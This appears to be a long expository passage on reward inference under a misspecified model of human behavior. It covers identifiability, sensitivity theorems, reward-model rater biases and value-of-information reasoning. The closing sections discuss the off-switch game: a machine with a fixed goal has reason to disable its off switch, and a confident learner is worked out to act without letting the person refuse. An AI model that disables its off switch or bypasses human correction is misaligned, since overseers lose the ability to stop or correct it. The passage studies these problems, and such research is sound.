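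The numbers v(s) are arbitrary, so there are many such rewards. Setting them all to zero and α to 1 gives the logarithmic reward that Rawat and Rust describe. The construction also works if the person is tempted, short-sighted or choosing by the day of the week. If the learner considers all possible rewards, no behavior of this kind in a single environment can contradict the assumption of maximum causal entropy.

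Skalse and Abate point out that the same is true of Boltzmann rationality. Even an action that the person never takes would do little to refute it, since most sensible algorithms would just assign that action a very low probability. The optimal planner is easier to refute. If the learner is sure that one dessert is better, a single choice of the other proves that the person is not optimal. Practitioners prefer assumptions that tolerate human error, and these are also the hardest to refute from behavior.

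### Data that would expose the error

An assumed planner can be tested when the learner has more choice probabilities to fit than free numbers in the reward. In the earlier case of ten states and three actions, the learner can always fit the 20 choice probabilities because it has 30 rewards to adjust. Suppose it also watches the person in a second environment with the same states, actions and rewards, but different consequences. It now has 40 probabilities to fit. Cao and colleagues show that, if the planner is right, two sufficiently different environments or two different discount factors determine the reward up to a constant. The learner then has only 29 numbers with which to fit 40 probabilities, so the behavior has to satisfy 11 extra conditions. A person with a different planner would usually violate some of them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse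 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two environments to determine the reward up to a constant, and extends it to three.

Even this test would miss some biases. If a person plans as though cake were worth 2 more than it is, they behave in every environment exactly like an unbiased person whose reward for cake is 2 higher. To detect such a bias, the learner needs situations in which the temptation to eat cake changes while the person's liking for it stays the same.

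For example, the learner could ask the person to order some desserts a week ahead, when cake may not be tempting. The tempted fruit lover would order cake only 35% of the time, while the learner expects 80%. With 50 desserts ordered ahead and 50 chosen at the time, the gap would be about four and a half times its standard error, which is strong evidence against the learner's model of the person.

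The learner would detect the gap only if it checked for it. If it added both kinds of choices to its data, it would settle on the value of d that predicts the average rate of 58%, which is 0.30. No single value fits both rates, so the smallest KL divergence is now above zero, and more data won't reduce it. Yet the posterior narrows as usual. After 1,000 choices, its standard deviation is 0.06, and it still puts almost all its probability on the person preferring cake. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, so the posterior doesn't show that all of them fit badly.

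Another option is to watch people in tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes this as a pragmatic response to misspecification. In one study it cites, researchers used the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle to estimate how skilled drivers were. If the assumed planner cannot explain how people behave in such a task, the planner is wrong, at least for that task. But this method requires somebody to know the reward, and the person's biases have to be the same in the task where the learner has to infer the reward.

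A failed test also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. If a person orders fruit a week ahead but chooses cake on the day, they may be tempted, or they may have learned something about their appetite in the meantime, as in Strack and Taubinsky's example of the two snacks.

### When the learner's actions shape what it sees

So far the learner has only watched, but a machine that serves someone also acts, and its actions can change the behavior it learns from. Esponda and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, observes the consequence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using a model that may be wrong. They prove that its posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best, but fit is now an average over the agent's actions, weighted by how often it has taken each. The pseudo-true value can therefore move as the agent's behavior changes.

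Suppose the counter always has both desserts, and each day the learner puts in front whichever one it thinks the person prefers. The person prefers fruit by 0.614 but feels a pull of 2 toward whichever dessert is in front, so they take cake 80% of the time when cake is in front and 7% of the time when fruit is. The learner assumes that position makes no difference.

If the learner always puts cake in front, its estimate of d settles at 1.386, so it keeps cake there. If it always puts fruit in front, the estimate settles at −2.61, so it keeps fruit there. Both beliefs are self-confirming, but the first gets the person's preference backward, while the second exaggerates their liking for fruit and still leads to the right action. Which belief the learner settles on depends on its early experience, because the pooled data favor cake once cake has been in front on more than about 59% of days.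 A learner that starts with no opinion, and tosses a coin whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, has about a 38% chance of ending up with cake in front forever.

Once the learner's posterior has settled, its predictions come true. Swapping the desserts' positions for a few weeks would reveal the mistake, but a learner that assumes position is irrelevant expects to gain nothing from the experiment.

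Esponda and colleagues call a pattern of behavior an *equilibrium* if the agent would choose it given the beliefs that best fit the data the pattern produces. They prove that if the share of time the agent spends on each action settles, it settles on an equilibrium. They also show that some equilibria are unstable. Mixing the two displays so that cake is in front on exactly 59% of days would be an unstable equilibrium, because any small departure from that share would grow.

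In other cases the learner never settles on an action. In one of their examples, each action succeeds only in a situation that the action makes less likely, and the agent believes that its actions have no effect. At the counter, this corresponds to a person who, three times out of four, asks for whichever dessert is missing. If the learner stocks only cake, most requests are for fruit, so it switches to fruit, and then most requests are for cake. It keeps switching forever, but in the long run it stocks each dessert half the time, and its belief settles on the person wanting each equally often. It expects to stock the right dessert half the time but does so only a quarter of the time, so it could detect the error by counting its successes.

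Esponda and colleagues prove that when the agent is learning a single number between two limits, its belief always settles under fairly mild conditions, even if its actions do not. With more unknowns, the belief may not settle. In their example with three actions, the agent again fails to realize that its actions affect what it sees. The evidence from each action leads it to switch to another, and it cycles through the three forever. Because its beliefs depend on everything it has seen, it needs more new data to change its mind in each round, so each round takes longer than the one before. Someone who saw only part of a late round could easily think that the agent's beliefs had settled.

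## How far the inferred reward can be from the true one

In the previous section, a learner that ignored a temptation of 2 overestimated the person's liking for cake by 2 and became certain that the person preferred it. Ignoring so strong a temptation is a large mistake. A learner that used what psychologists know about human biases might have a planner that was only slightly wrong. Whether that would be good enough depends on how much errors in the planner affect the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues conclude that small errors in the planner usually cause only small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even arbitrarily small errors in the planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

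### A deviation hidden in the data

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of numbers, θ. The learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its assumed planner. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between this θ and the true one. The error in the planner is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the planner predicts for the same reward. They also assume that the data would determine a single θ if the learner knew the true planner. They call this assumption rather strong, but make it to separate the effect of a wrong planner from the effect of non-identifiability.

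Their first result, Theorem 2, shows that a learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even when its assumed planner predicts that person's behavior almost exactly, in every state and under every reward. Such a person is possible for any task with continuous actions, such as steering, any assumed planner and any finite list of observed actions. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error does not come from unusual data.

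The proof constructs the person after the data are in:

1. The learner applies its assumed planner to the data and infers some θ.
2. Choose a true reward far away from it.
3. Let the person act as the assumed planner predicts, except that under the true reward they are unusually drawn to tiny intervals around the actions in the data.
4. Make the intervals so narrow that the person's overall behavior hardly changes.

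A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a low θ means that they find low numbers more rewarding. The learner sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers extremely close to 1 than their reward alone would. A learner that knew about this quirk would infer the true reward, because only that reward makes the observed choice so likely.

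The "half" in the theorem is slightly too strong. If the learner's estimate falls in the middle of the range, no candidate is farther away than half the range, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. In general, the construction guarantees an error of only about a quarter of the maximum, which is still large.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the person's quirk has to match the exact actions in the data. It is also less worrying because the intervals contain so little total probability that the person would rarely return to them, so a large second batch of data would lead the learner close to the true reward.

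### When the error shrinks with the planner's error

The positive result, Theorem 3, assumes *strong log-concavity*, meaning that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the planner's KL divergence. This divergence is an average over the states the person visits, under their true reward only, so the planner's errors at other states or under other rewards don't affect the bound.

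Suppose the learner has unlimited data. As in the previous section, let K(θ) be the KL divergence between the person's real behavior and the assumed planner's prediction for reward θ.

1. The learner settles on the θ at which K is smallest.
2. Log-concavity makes K rise away from that point by at least c/2 times the squared distance.
3. At the true reward, K equals the planner's error, so the squared distance to the true reward is at most 2/c times that error.

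At the counter, suppose the learner considers values of d between −1.386 and 1.386, which makes c equal to 0.16. For the fruit lover with a temptation of 2, the planner's error is 0.42, so the bound on the squared error is 5.3 and the estimate of d can be off by at most 2.3. It is actually off by 2. If the temptation is only 0.2, the planner's error falls to 0.005, and the estimate of d can be off by at most 0.24. In this case a nearly right planner does give a nearly right reward. The learner infers that d is −0.414 instead of −0.614 and correctly stocks fruit.

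Log-concavity roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues report that many natural biases meet the condition, but they give a simple exception. In a three-by-three grid, going up from the center is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it typically holds.

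Two corollaries bound the planner's error for particular biases. One covers people with false beliefs about how the world works, such as those who underestimate inertia or overestimate their control over chance events. The other covers *myopia*, in which the person's discount factor is lower than the learner assumes. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the myopia corollary limits the KL divergence to 40. A planner that predicted both actions with equal probability would have a divergence of at most 0.69, so the corollary gives no useful guarantee here, although the real error may be small.

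### Simulated biases and ten players

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations. In three small grids, an agent could go past squares of lava to try for a distant goal worth 3, or stop at a waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed the agent was noisy but unbiased. Some agents underestimated their chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew more slowly than the planner's error, as they expected from the theorem.

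They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flights of simulated pilots, which either misjudged the power of their engines or had stopped training early.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a planner that flew almost perfectly, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation. The closer the planner came to the players' behavior, the smaller the error in the inferred position. The researchers saw no sign of a small error in the planner causing a large one in the reward.

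This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers improved the planner by mixing in the behavior it was supposed to predict, whereas someone modeling human biases has to get closer to that behavior without knowing what it is. The reward was also a single number, the pad's location, which the learner had to infer. The learner could assume that the players wanted to land on the pad, and did not have to consider that they might want to crash.

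### A distance based on what the reward recommends

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by squared distance, because a reward and the same reward multiplied by 100 can be very far apart yet rank all policies identically. Two rewards can also be very close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. If one person prefers cake by 0.1 and another prefers fruit by 0.1, their values of d differ by only 0.2, but a learner that confuses them will always stock the wrong dessert.

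They use a distance called STARC instead, which Skalse had introduced with other colleagues in 2023. To compare two rewards in a given environment:

1. Strip each reward of everything that makes no difference to the ranking of policies. This means taking the smallest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and by shifts between an action's possible outcomes that leave its expected reward unchanged.
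2. Rescale both results to length 1, unless one of them is zero.
3. Take half of the straight-line distance between them.

The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart, so a learner whose reward is 0.5 away from the true one has done about as well as picking one at random. The distance also bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. If a machine switches to a policy that scores higher under the wrong reward, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance always comes with a large possible loss.

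For a single repeated choice, the first step only subtracts the average reward. Suppose cake is worth 1, fruit 2 and stale bread −3, and the learner swaps the values of cake and fruit. The STARC distance is only 0.19, because the learner still correctly rates bread far below the other two. If cake and fruit are the only options, the same swap gives a distance of 1.

Skalse and Abate then define what it means for an assumed planner to be robust. It is *ε-robust* to a different, real planner if it meets three conditions:

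- Whenever the two planners produce the same behavior from two rewards, those rewards are at most ε apart.
- Rewards that the assumed planner cannot distinguish are also at most ε apart.
- The assumed planner can produce every policy that the real one can.

This is a worst-case definition, so a single bad pair of rewards violates it. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, Theorem 1 shows that the assumed planner is ε-robust exactly when the real person always acts as that planner would on some reward within ε of the true one. At the counter, the tempted person acts like an untempted one whose d is 2 higher, so the assumed planner is robust to the temptation only if adding 2 to d never changes the ranking by much.

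*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a reward near the true one explains the demonstrator's behavior, and proves that the inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator does. The result covers errors in the consistency parameter, which only rescale the reward. For other biases, someone still has to show that the reward that explains the behavior is near the true one.

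### How small errors become large ones

Skalse and Abate prove that an assumed planner is robust to all small deviations in behavior only if rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different behavior. They then prove that no planner whose behavior changes continuously with the reward can meet this condition under STARC, for any ε below 1. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous in this sense, so neither is robust to all small deviations.

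The counter shows why. With b = 1, someone who prefers fruit by 0.1 takes cake 47.5% of the time. If they also feel a temptation of 0.2 toward cake, they take it 52.5% of the time, the same rate as someone who prefers cake by 0.1 and feels no temptation. The planner's error is a KL divergence of 0.005 and the squared error in d is 0.04, but the STARC distance is 1. The learner always stocks cake, and the person loses 0.1 per serving, the most they could lose.

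Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help. The requirement does not exclude people who hardly care which option they get, because the size can come from a part of the reward that has no effect on choices. A reward function that gives cake 10.1 and fruit 10 is large, and so is one that gives cake 10 and fruit 10.1, but in both the difference between the desserts is only 0.1.

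A minimum on that difference would help, but the learner would need to know it in advance. Suppose the learner knew that everyone at the counter preferred one dessert to the other by at least 1. An untempted person would then take cake at least 73% of the time or at most 27%. A bias would have to change the rate by at least 46 percentage points before the learner mistook people who prefer one dessert for people who prefer the other.

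Errors in the discount factor can put the inferred reward further from the true one, even when people care a great deal. Suppose two people both count rewards one step later at 90% of their value. For the first, cake tastes better than fruit by 1 and has no later effects. For the second, cake tastes better by 91 but lowers their reward by 100 in the afternoon, one step later. The second person counts that loss as 90, so both value cake at 1 more than fruit overall and behave identically.

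Now suppose the learner uses a discount factor of 0.95, both to interpret the behavior and to judge what is good for the person. By that standard, cake is still better by 1 for the first person but worse by 4 for the second, since 91 − 95 = −4. Both people behave the same way, so the learner infers the same reward for both and must be wrong about at least one of them. A similar problem arises if 0.90 is the right standard, because many rewards explain the behavior under the learner's 0.95 but give different results under 0.90.

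Theorem 4 generalizes this. A planner that ignores potential shaping, as all the standard ones do, is not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate had expected otherwise in their earlier paper, writing that if the two discount factors were close, the learned reward would presumably rank policies similarly to the true one.

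Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors about how the environment works. On a slippery grid, for example, someone who steps right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Stepping right yields an average of 1 under both, so behavior on this grid can't be used to tell them apart. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the best move is right under the first reward and left under the second.

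### Why the verdicts differ

The two groups' results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function in their main results, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward once the planner is right. That assumption excludes the examples behind Theorems 4 and 5. The two people with different afternoons behave identically under their true planner, so they could not both be candidates in Hong and colleagues' setting. If the learner already knew that cake causes a loss of 10 in the person's afternoon and had to infer only how good it tastes, assuming 0.95 instead of 0.90 would change the inferred taste by only 0.5.

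Squared distance and STARC also measure error differently. Squared distance is in units of reward, so inferring that a person prefers cake by 0.1 when they actually prefer fruit by 0.1 counts as a small error. STARC compares the loss with the largest possible loss in that environment, so the same mistake counts as total error. Neither measure is always the better guide. A loss of 0.1 per serving matters little to a person, but if a machine pursues the inferred reward where more is at stake, small errors in many numbers can add up. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards, rather than the loss from acting on them, because a small disagreement can have large effects in some new environments.

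Skalse and Abate's results show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. Their discount example needs large immediate and later rewards that almost cancel out. This may be rare for desserts but is common enough for exercise, saving or surgery. They suggest that a narrower set of candidate rewards might avoid some of the negative results. Their earlier paper gives an extreme example of this, in which only one transition in the environment carries any reward. The discount factor then does no harm, but only because it no longer affects which policy is best.

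*Supervised Reward Inference* cites both groups as evidence that inference is brittle, including in continuous control, but omits the more hopeful half of Hong and colleagues' findings. Their bound is the better guide when a designer knows the form of the reward and lacks only a few numbers, as in Lunar Lander. A machine that has to learn what someone wants from life is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting, because almost any reward is possible at the start and narrowing the candidates requires prior knowledge about people.

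### Knowing the type of bias

Other experiments compared two learners, one that knows roughly how a person is biased and one that assumes ordinary noise. *Human irrationality* did this in simulations, because researchers can't check an inference about a real person without already knowing what that person wants. It covered eight types of departure from perfect rationality, including optimism, several forms of short-sightedness, and the illusion of control. The main tests used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards.

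Learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes scored worse than they would have by ignoring the behavior and keeping their prior. The score was the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to the true reward. A learner that keeps its prior always assigns the true reward a probability of 1/64, but one that concentrates on a wrong reward, as Berk's theorem leads us to expect, can assign it a probability near zero.

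Knowing the exact strength of the bias mattered much less than knowing its type. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that knew the person was short-sighted but confused a low discount factor with a limit on how many steps ahead the person plans. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that an approximate model is worth having, at least when it gets the general type of bias right.

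A bias that the learner understands can even make behavior more informative. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge between two others, and the learner had to infer how much the driver cared about speed from four equally likely values. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared a lot.

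| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of a best-fit estimate to the true reward (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The 25% in the last row is no better than guessing. The learner knew the planning horizon in every case, so these figures show how much a learner can infer with a correct model of a bias, not how well it would do without one.

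### Mistaking a beginner for an expert

Most learners also assume that the person's behavior does not change during observation. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested what happens when the demonstrator is still learning. Their demonstrator moved around a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewards of unknown value. It started with no information about the value of its actions and improved its estimates after each attempt. There were 25 possible pairs of reward values, so the learner initially gave the true pair a 4% probability.

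After 181 attempts, a learner that assumed the demonstrator was a fixed Boltzmann-rational agent assigned the true reward a probability of barely more than 4%. Treating a fixed agent as one that was still learning was about as bad. A learner that correctly modeled the demonstrator as learning did much better, even when it had the details wrong. For example, one setting in the model controls how much the demonstrator relies on the rewards it went on to collect rather than on its own estimates of what comes next. When the true setting was 0.5, the learner assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed setting from 0 to 0.8.

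The learner's inferences were worst for the demonstrator's earliest attempts and improved as the demonstrator became steadier. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common approach of letting people practice before recording them.

But early attempts can be very informative to a learner that interprets them correctly. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, a person who likes either apples or bananas chooses between two actions that, in the extreme case, have no effect on which fruit arrives. An expert's choices then reveal nothing about which fruit they like, but a beginner who gets an apple will tend to repeat the action if they like apples and switch if they wanted a banana. Giles and Chan also built an environment with four rewards that differed only by shaping, so a fixed Boltzmann-rational agent behaved identically under all of them. When the demonstrator was still learning and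 not too noisy, 500 attempts were enough to identify the correct reward.

For Hong and colleagues' pilots that had stopped training early, the error shrank smoothly the closer the pilots were to fully trained. This seems to conflict with Giles and Chan's result, but each pilot flew the same way throughout, whereas Giles and Chan's demonstrator changed while the learner watched. Their learner was wrong about the kind of process that produced the data, which did more harm than being wrong about the process's settings.

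### Biases of human raters

Reward models trained on human comparisons usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which has no term for temptation, so they treat anything that sways a rater, such as length or confidence, as part of what the rater wants. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that even unlimited comparisons do not fully determine the reward, and that the data may not distinguish a feature that merely sways raters from one that matters.

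A feature can have a fairly weak influence on each rating and still have a strong effect on the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of two responses used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If the responses were otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula would assign the structure a reward of 0.64. A reward model that had learned only this preference would score the structured response higher every time, even though annotators chose the plain one about a third of the time.

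Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models on pairs of responses that a language model had rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. The models preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and across five features the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36).

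Some of these errors are therefore not faithful copies of human biases. Reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, which suggests that they had exaggerated weak patterns in the training data. They disagreed with people least often on lists, only about 15% of the time. But if people choose lists partly because they look organized, a model that agrees with people has learned that weakness too, and comparing the model with more human choices will not reveal the problem.

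*BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs of responses in which people preferred the shorter one, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that scores the longer responses higher has overestimated how much the raters like length, but a model that ranks these pairs correctly may still overestimate it. The paper defines length bias as a preference about length that is independent of quality, so someone has to judge quality separately to identify the bias.

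Math problems provide such a judgment, because an answer can become much longer without becoming more correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used correct answers padded to an average of 477 words and found that an older reward model favored wordiness. Some newer models penalized it, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for the bias.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. They explain that the penalty left in place other features that raised the score, and training then reinforced those more strongly.

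Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the set, because training leads the language model to produce responses that the set does not represent. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included the evidence needed to show that it had worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained on examples that count against each bias, which reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% on their test pairs. By Lamparth and colleagues' argument, that improvement alone would not show how a language model trained on the corrected reward would behave.

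Hong and colleagues' bound has a similar limit, because it uses the planner's average error in the states the person visited, and a machine pursuing the inferred reward may visit others. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. Their own experiment used trivia questions, which have known answers, so they could detect the drop in accuracy. There is usually no known answer for how much raters actually prefer lists, and their choices reflect any bias toward lists as well as that preference.

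## When a learner stops asking

A machine that works for someone can ask what they want, or propose a plan and wait for approval. If it always did this, a mistaken belief about their reward would do limited harm, because the person could correct the mistake before the machine acted. But questions take up the person's time, so the machine has to decide whether an answer is worth having. It estimates this from its own posterior, and if that posterior is concentrated on the wrong reward, the machine will see little reason to ask.

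### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning an answer before acting. To calculate it, the learner works out what it would do after each possible answer:

value of information = [sum over answers of P(answer) × value of the best action after that answer] − value of the best action now

All these values are expectations under the learner's current beliefs. The usual rule is to ask as long as the value of information exceeds what the learner loses by asking.

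*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If a learner maximizes expected reward and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, free information never has negative value for it. The learner can always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway, so it can't expect to end up worse off. The answer has positive value only if it might change what the learner does.

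Let stocking fruit at the counter be worth 0 and stocking cake be worth d per serving. Suppose a learner plans to stock cake but can first find out the true value of d. If d is positive, it stocks cake as planned and gains nothing from the answer. If d is negative, it switches to fruit and saves the person a loss of |d| per serving. A perfect answer is therefore worth the probability that the person prefers fruit, multiplied by the average size of that preference when they do.

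### Confident and wrong

The learner that assumes no temptation ends up with a posterior for d that is roughly a bell curve, with mean m = 1.386 and standard deviation s = 2.5/√n after n choices. For a bell curve, the value of a perfect answer is

s × [φ(m/s) − (m/s) × Φ(−m/s)]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and Φ(−m/s) is the area in the tail beyond it. The calculation gives:

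- After 10 choices, s = 0.791 and m/s = 1.753, so the value is 0.791 × (0.08575 − 0.06972) = 0.0127.
- After 100 choices, s = 0.25 and m/s = 5.545, so the value is 0.25 × (8.40 × 10⁻⁸ − 8.15 × 10⁻⁸), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The exact posterior is slightly lopsided and gives even lower figures, such as 0.005 after 10 choices.

These values are per serving, so an answer that guides many servings is worth more. But after 100 choices, a learner planning to stock the counter for 10,000 servings still values a perfect answer at about 6 millionths in total. The person is in fact the tempted fruit lover and loses 0.614 per serving, so the answer would save them more than 6,000 over those 10,000 servings.

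Suppose the person objects without being asked and says they prefer fruit, and the learner thinks such statements are right 99 times out of 100. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the learner's odds on fruit by 99. The probability it gives fruit rises from 2 in 10 billion to only 2 in 100 million, so it keeps stocking cake.

### Questions that can't change the decision

A learner that knows about temptation can stop asking for a different reason. Take the earlier one with odds of 3 to 1 on a liking for cake (d = 1.386) over temptation (d = −0.614). Its sums are:

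- Stocking cake now is worth 0.75 × 1.386 − 0.25 × 0.614 = 0.886.
- Learning the truth first is worth 0.75 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.040, because the learner would stock fruit for the fruit lover.
- The truth is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.614 = 0.153 per serving.

Learning the truth would be worth far more to this learner than to the confident one, but watching another ordinary choice will not reveal it. Under both explanations, the person chooses cake with a probability of 80%, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after either choice, and stocking cake is still worth 0.886. The value of the observation is 0.8 × 0.886 + 0.2 × 0.886 − 0.886 = 0. If watching has any downside, the learner should stop. Asking "cake or fruit?" while the person is looking at the cake may be no better, since temptation can affect what they say as well as what they take.

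An informative observation can also be worth nothing if it wouldn't change what the learner does. Suppose the learner asks the person to order one dessert a week ahead, when the cake isn't tempting. The cake lover would order cake 80% of the time and the fruit lover 35% of the time, so the order reduces the learner's uncertainty by about 0.12 bits on average. But even if the person orders fruit, the probability that they are the cake lover falls only to 48%, and stocking cake is still worth 0.35, so the learner would stock cake whichever dessert the person ordered.

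Two advance orders are worth something. If both are for fruit, which has a probability of 13.5%, the learner switches to fruit. The expected gain is

0.25 × 0.649² × 0.614 − 0.75 × 0.2² × 1.386 = 0.023

The first term is the loss the learner avoids if the person is the fruit lover, and the second is what it gives up if the person is a cake lover who happened to order fruit twice. A learner that evaluates one question at a time would never place the first order, even if it cost almost nothing.

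### Assistants that weigh each question

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the rule to assistants built on language models. When a user makes an ambiguous request, their method, REVOIR, decides whether to ask for clarification:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
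2. For each candidate question, the method samples one of these meanings, simulates the answer of a user who had it in mind, and updates the weights.
3. It estimates how well the assistant could then act, averages over the simulated answers, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
4. The assistant asks only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting immediately.

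Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions to compare REVOIR with two other versions. One chose what to ask by how much it would reduce uncertainty, and the other kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, all three gave about equally correct answers, but the other two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Like the single advance order at the counter, the extra questions provided information that did not improve the answer.

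In the other test, an assistant planned household tasks, such as making an omelet, for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users like those in its examples and 56.0% for new users. An assistant that the benchmark's creators had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without any examples, REVOIR nearly matched an assistant that always asked, satisfying about half of the preferences with one eleventh as many questions.

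A learner sometimes needs less input from the user if it acts first and lets the user object. REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections when users could correct an answer afterwards. Ordinary language-model assistants already asked very few questions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that they generally asked even fewer when set to reason for longer.

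These results show that the rule works well when answers are informative. Language models played the users, who each had a definite intent and could state it. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from these simulated users, so the method did not depend on a perfect model. However, none of the simulated users wanted one thing and was tempted by another. The method also looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation, so it could miss a pair of questions like the two advance orders.

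### The off-switch game

The same calculation applies to whether a machine will let someone stop it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine uncertain about its goal can have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

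| Robot's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, U or 0. If the robot doesn't wait, it can get at most the larger of 0 and the expected value of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot learns the sign of U from the human's decision, and its gain from waiting is the value of that information.

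Stocking the counter is the same game if the learner proposes cake and stocks fruit if refused. The gain from waiting is then the value of a perfect answer, calculated above. The theorem applies even to the confident learner after 100 choices, but for that learner even a small loss from waiting would outweigh the gain.

The human's decision has to depend on U. If the human switched the robot off at random, as lightning might, waiting would be worth only some fraction of the expected value of U, and the robot would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. Real people fall in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who usually decides correctly but makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

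gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is the human overruling what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is the benefit of corrections being more likely when the robot is wrong, and the second is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

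The confident learner at the counter would treat an adult the same way. Suppose it has watched 100 choices and expects the person's approval to be as noisy as their choices, so that they would reject cake about 20% of the time. Its gain from waiting is 0.0625 × 0.16 − 1.386 × 0.203 = −0.27. The gain is negative because the learner takes nearly every refusal to be a mistake, so it would act without giving the person a chance to refuse.

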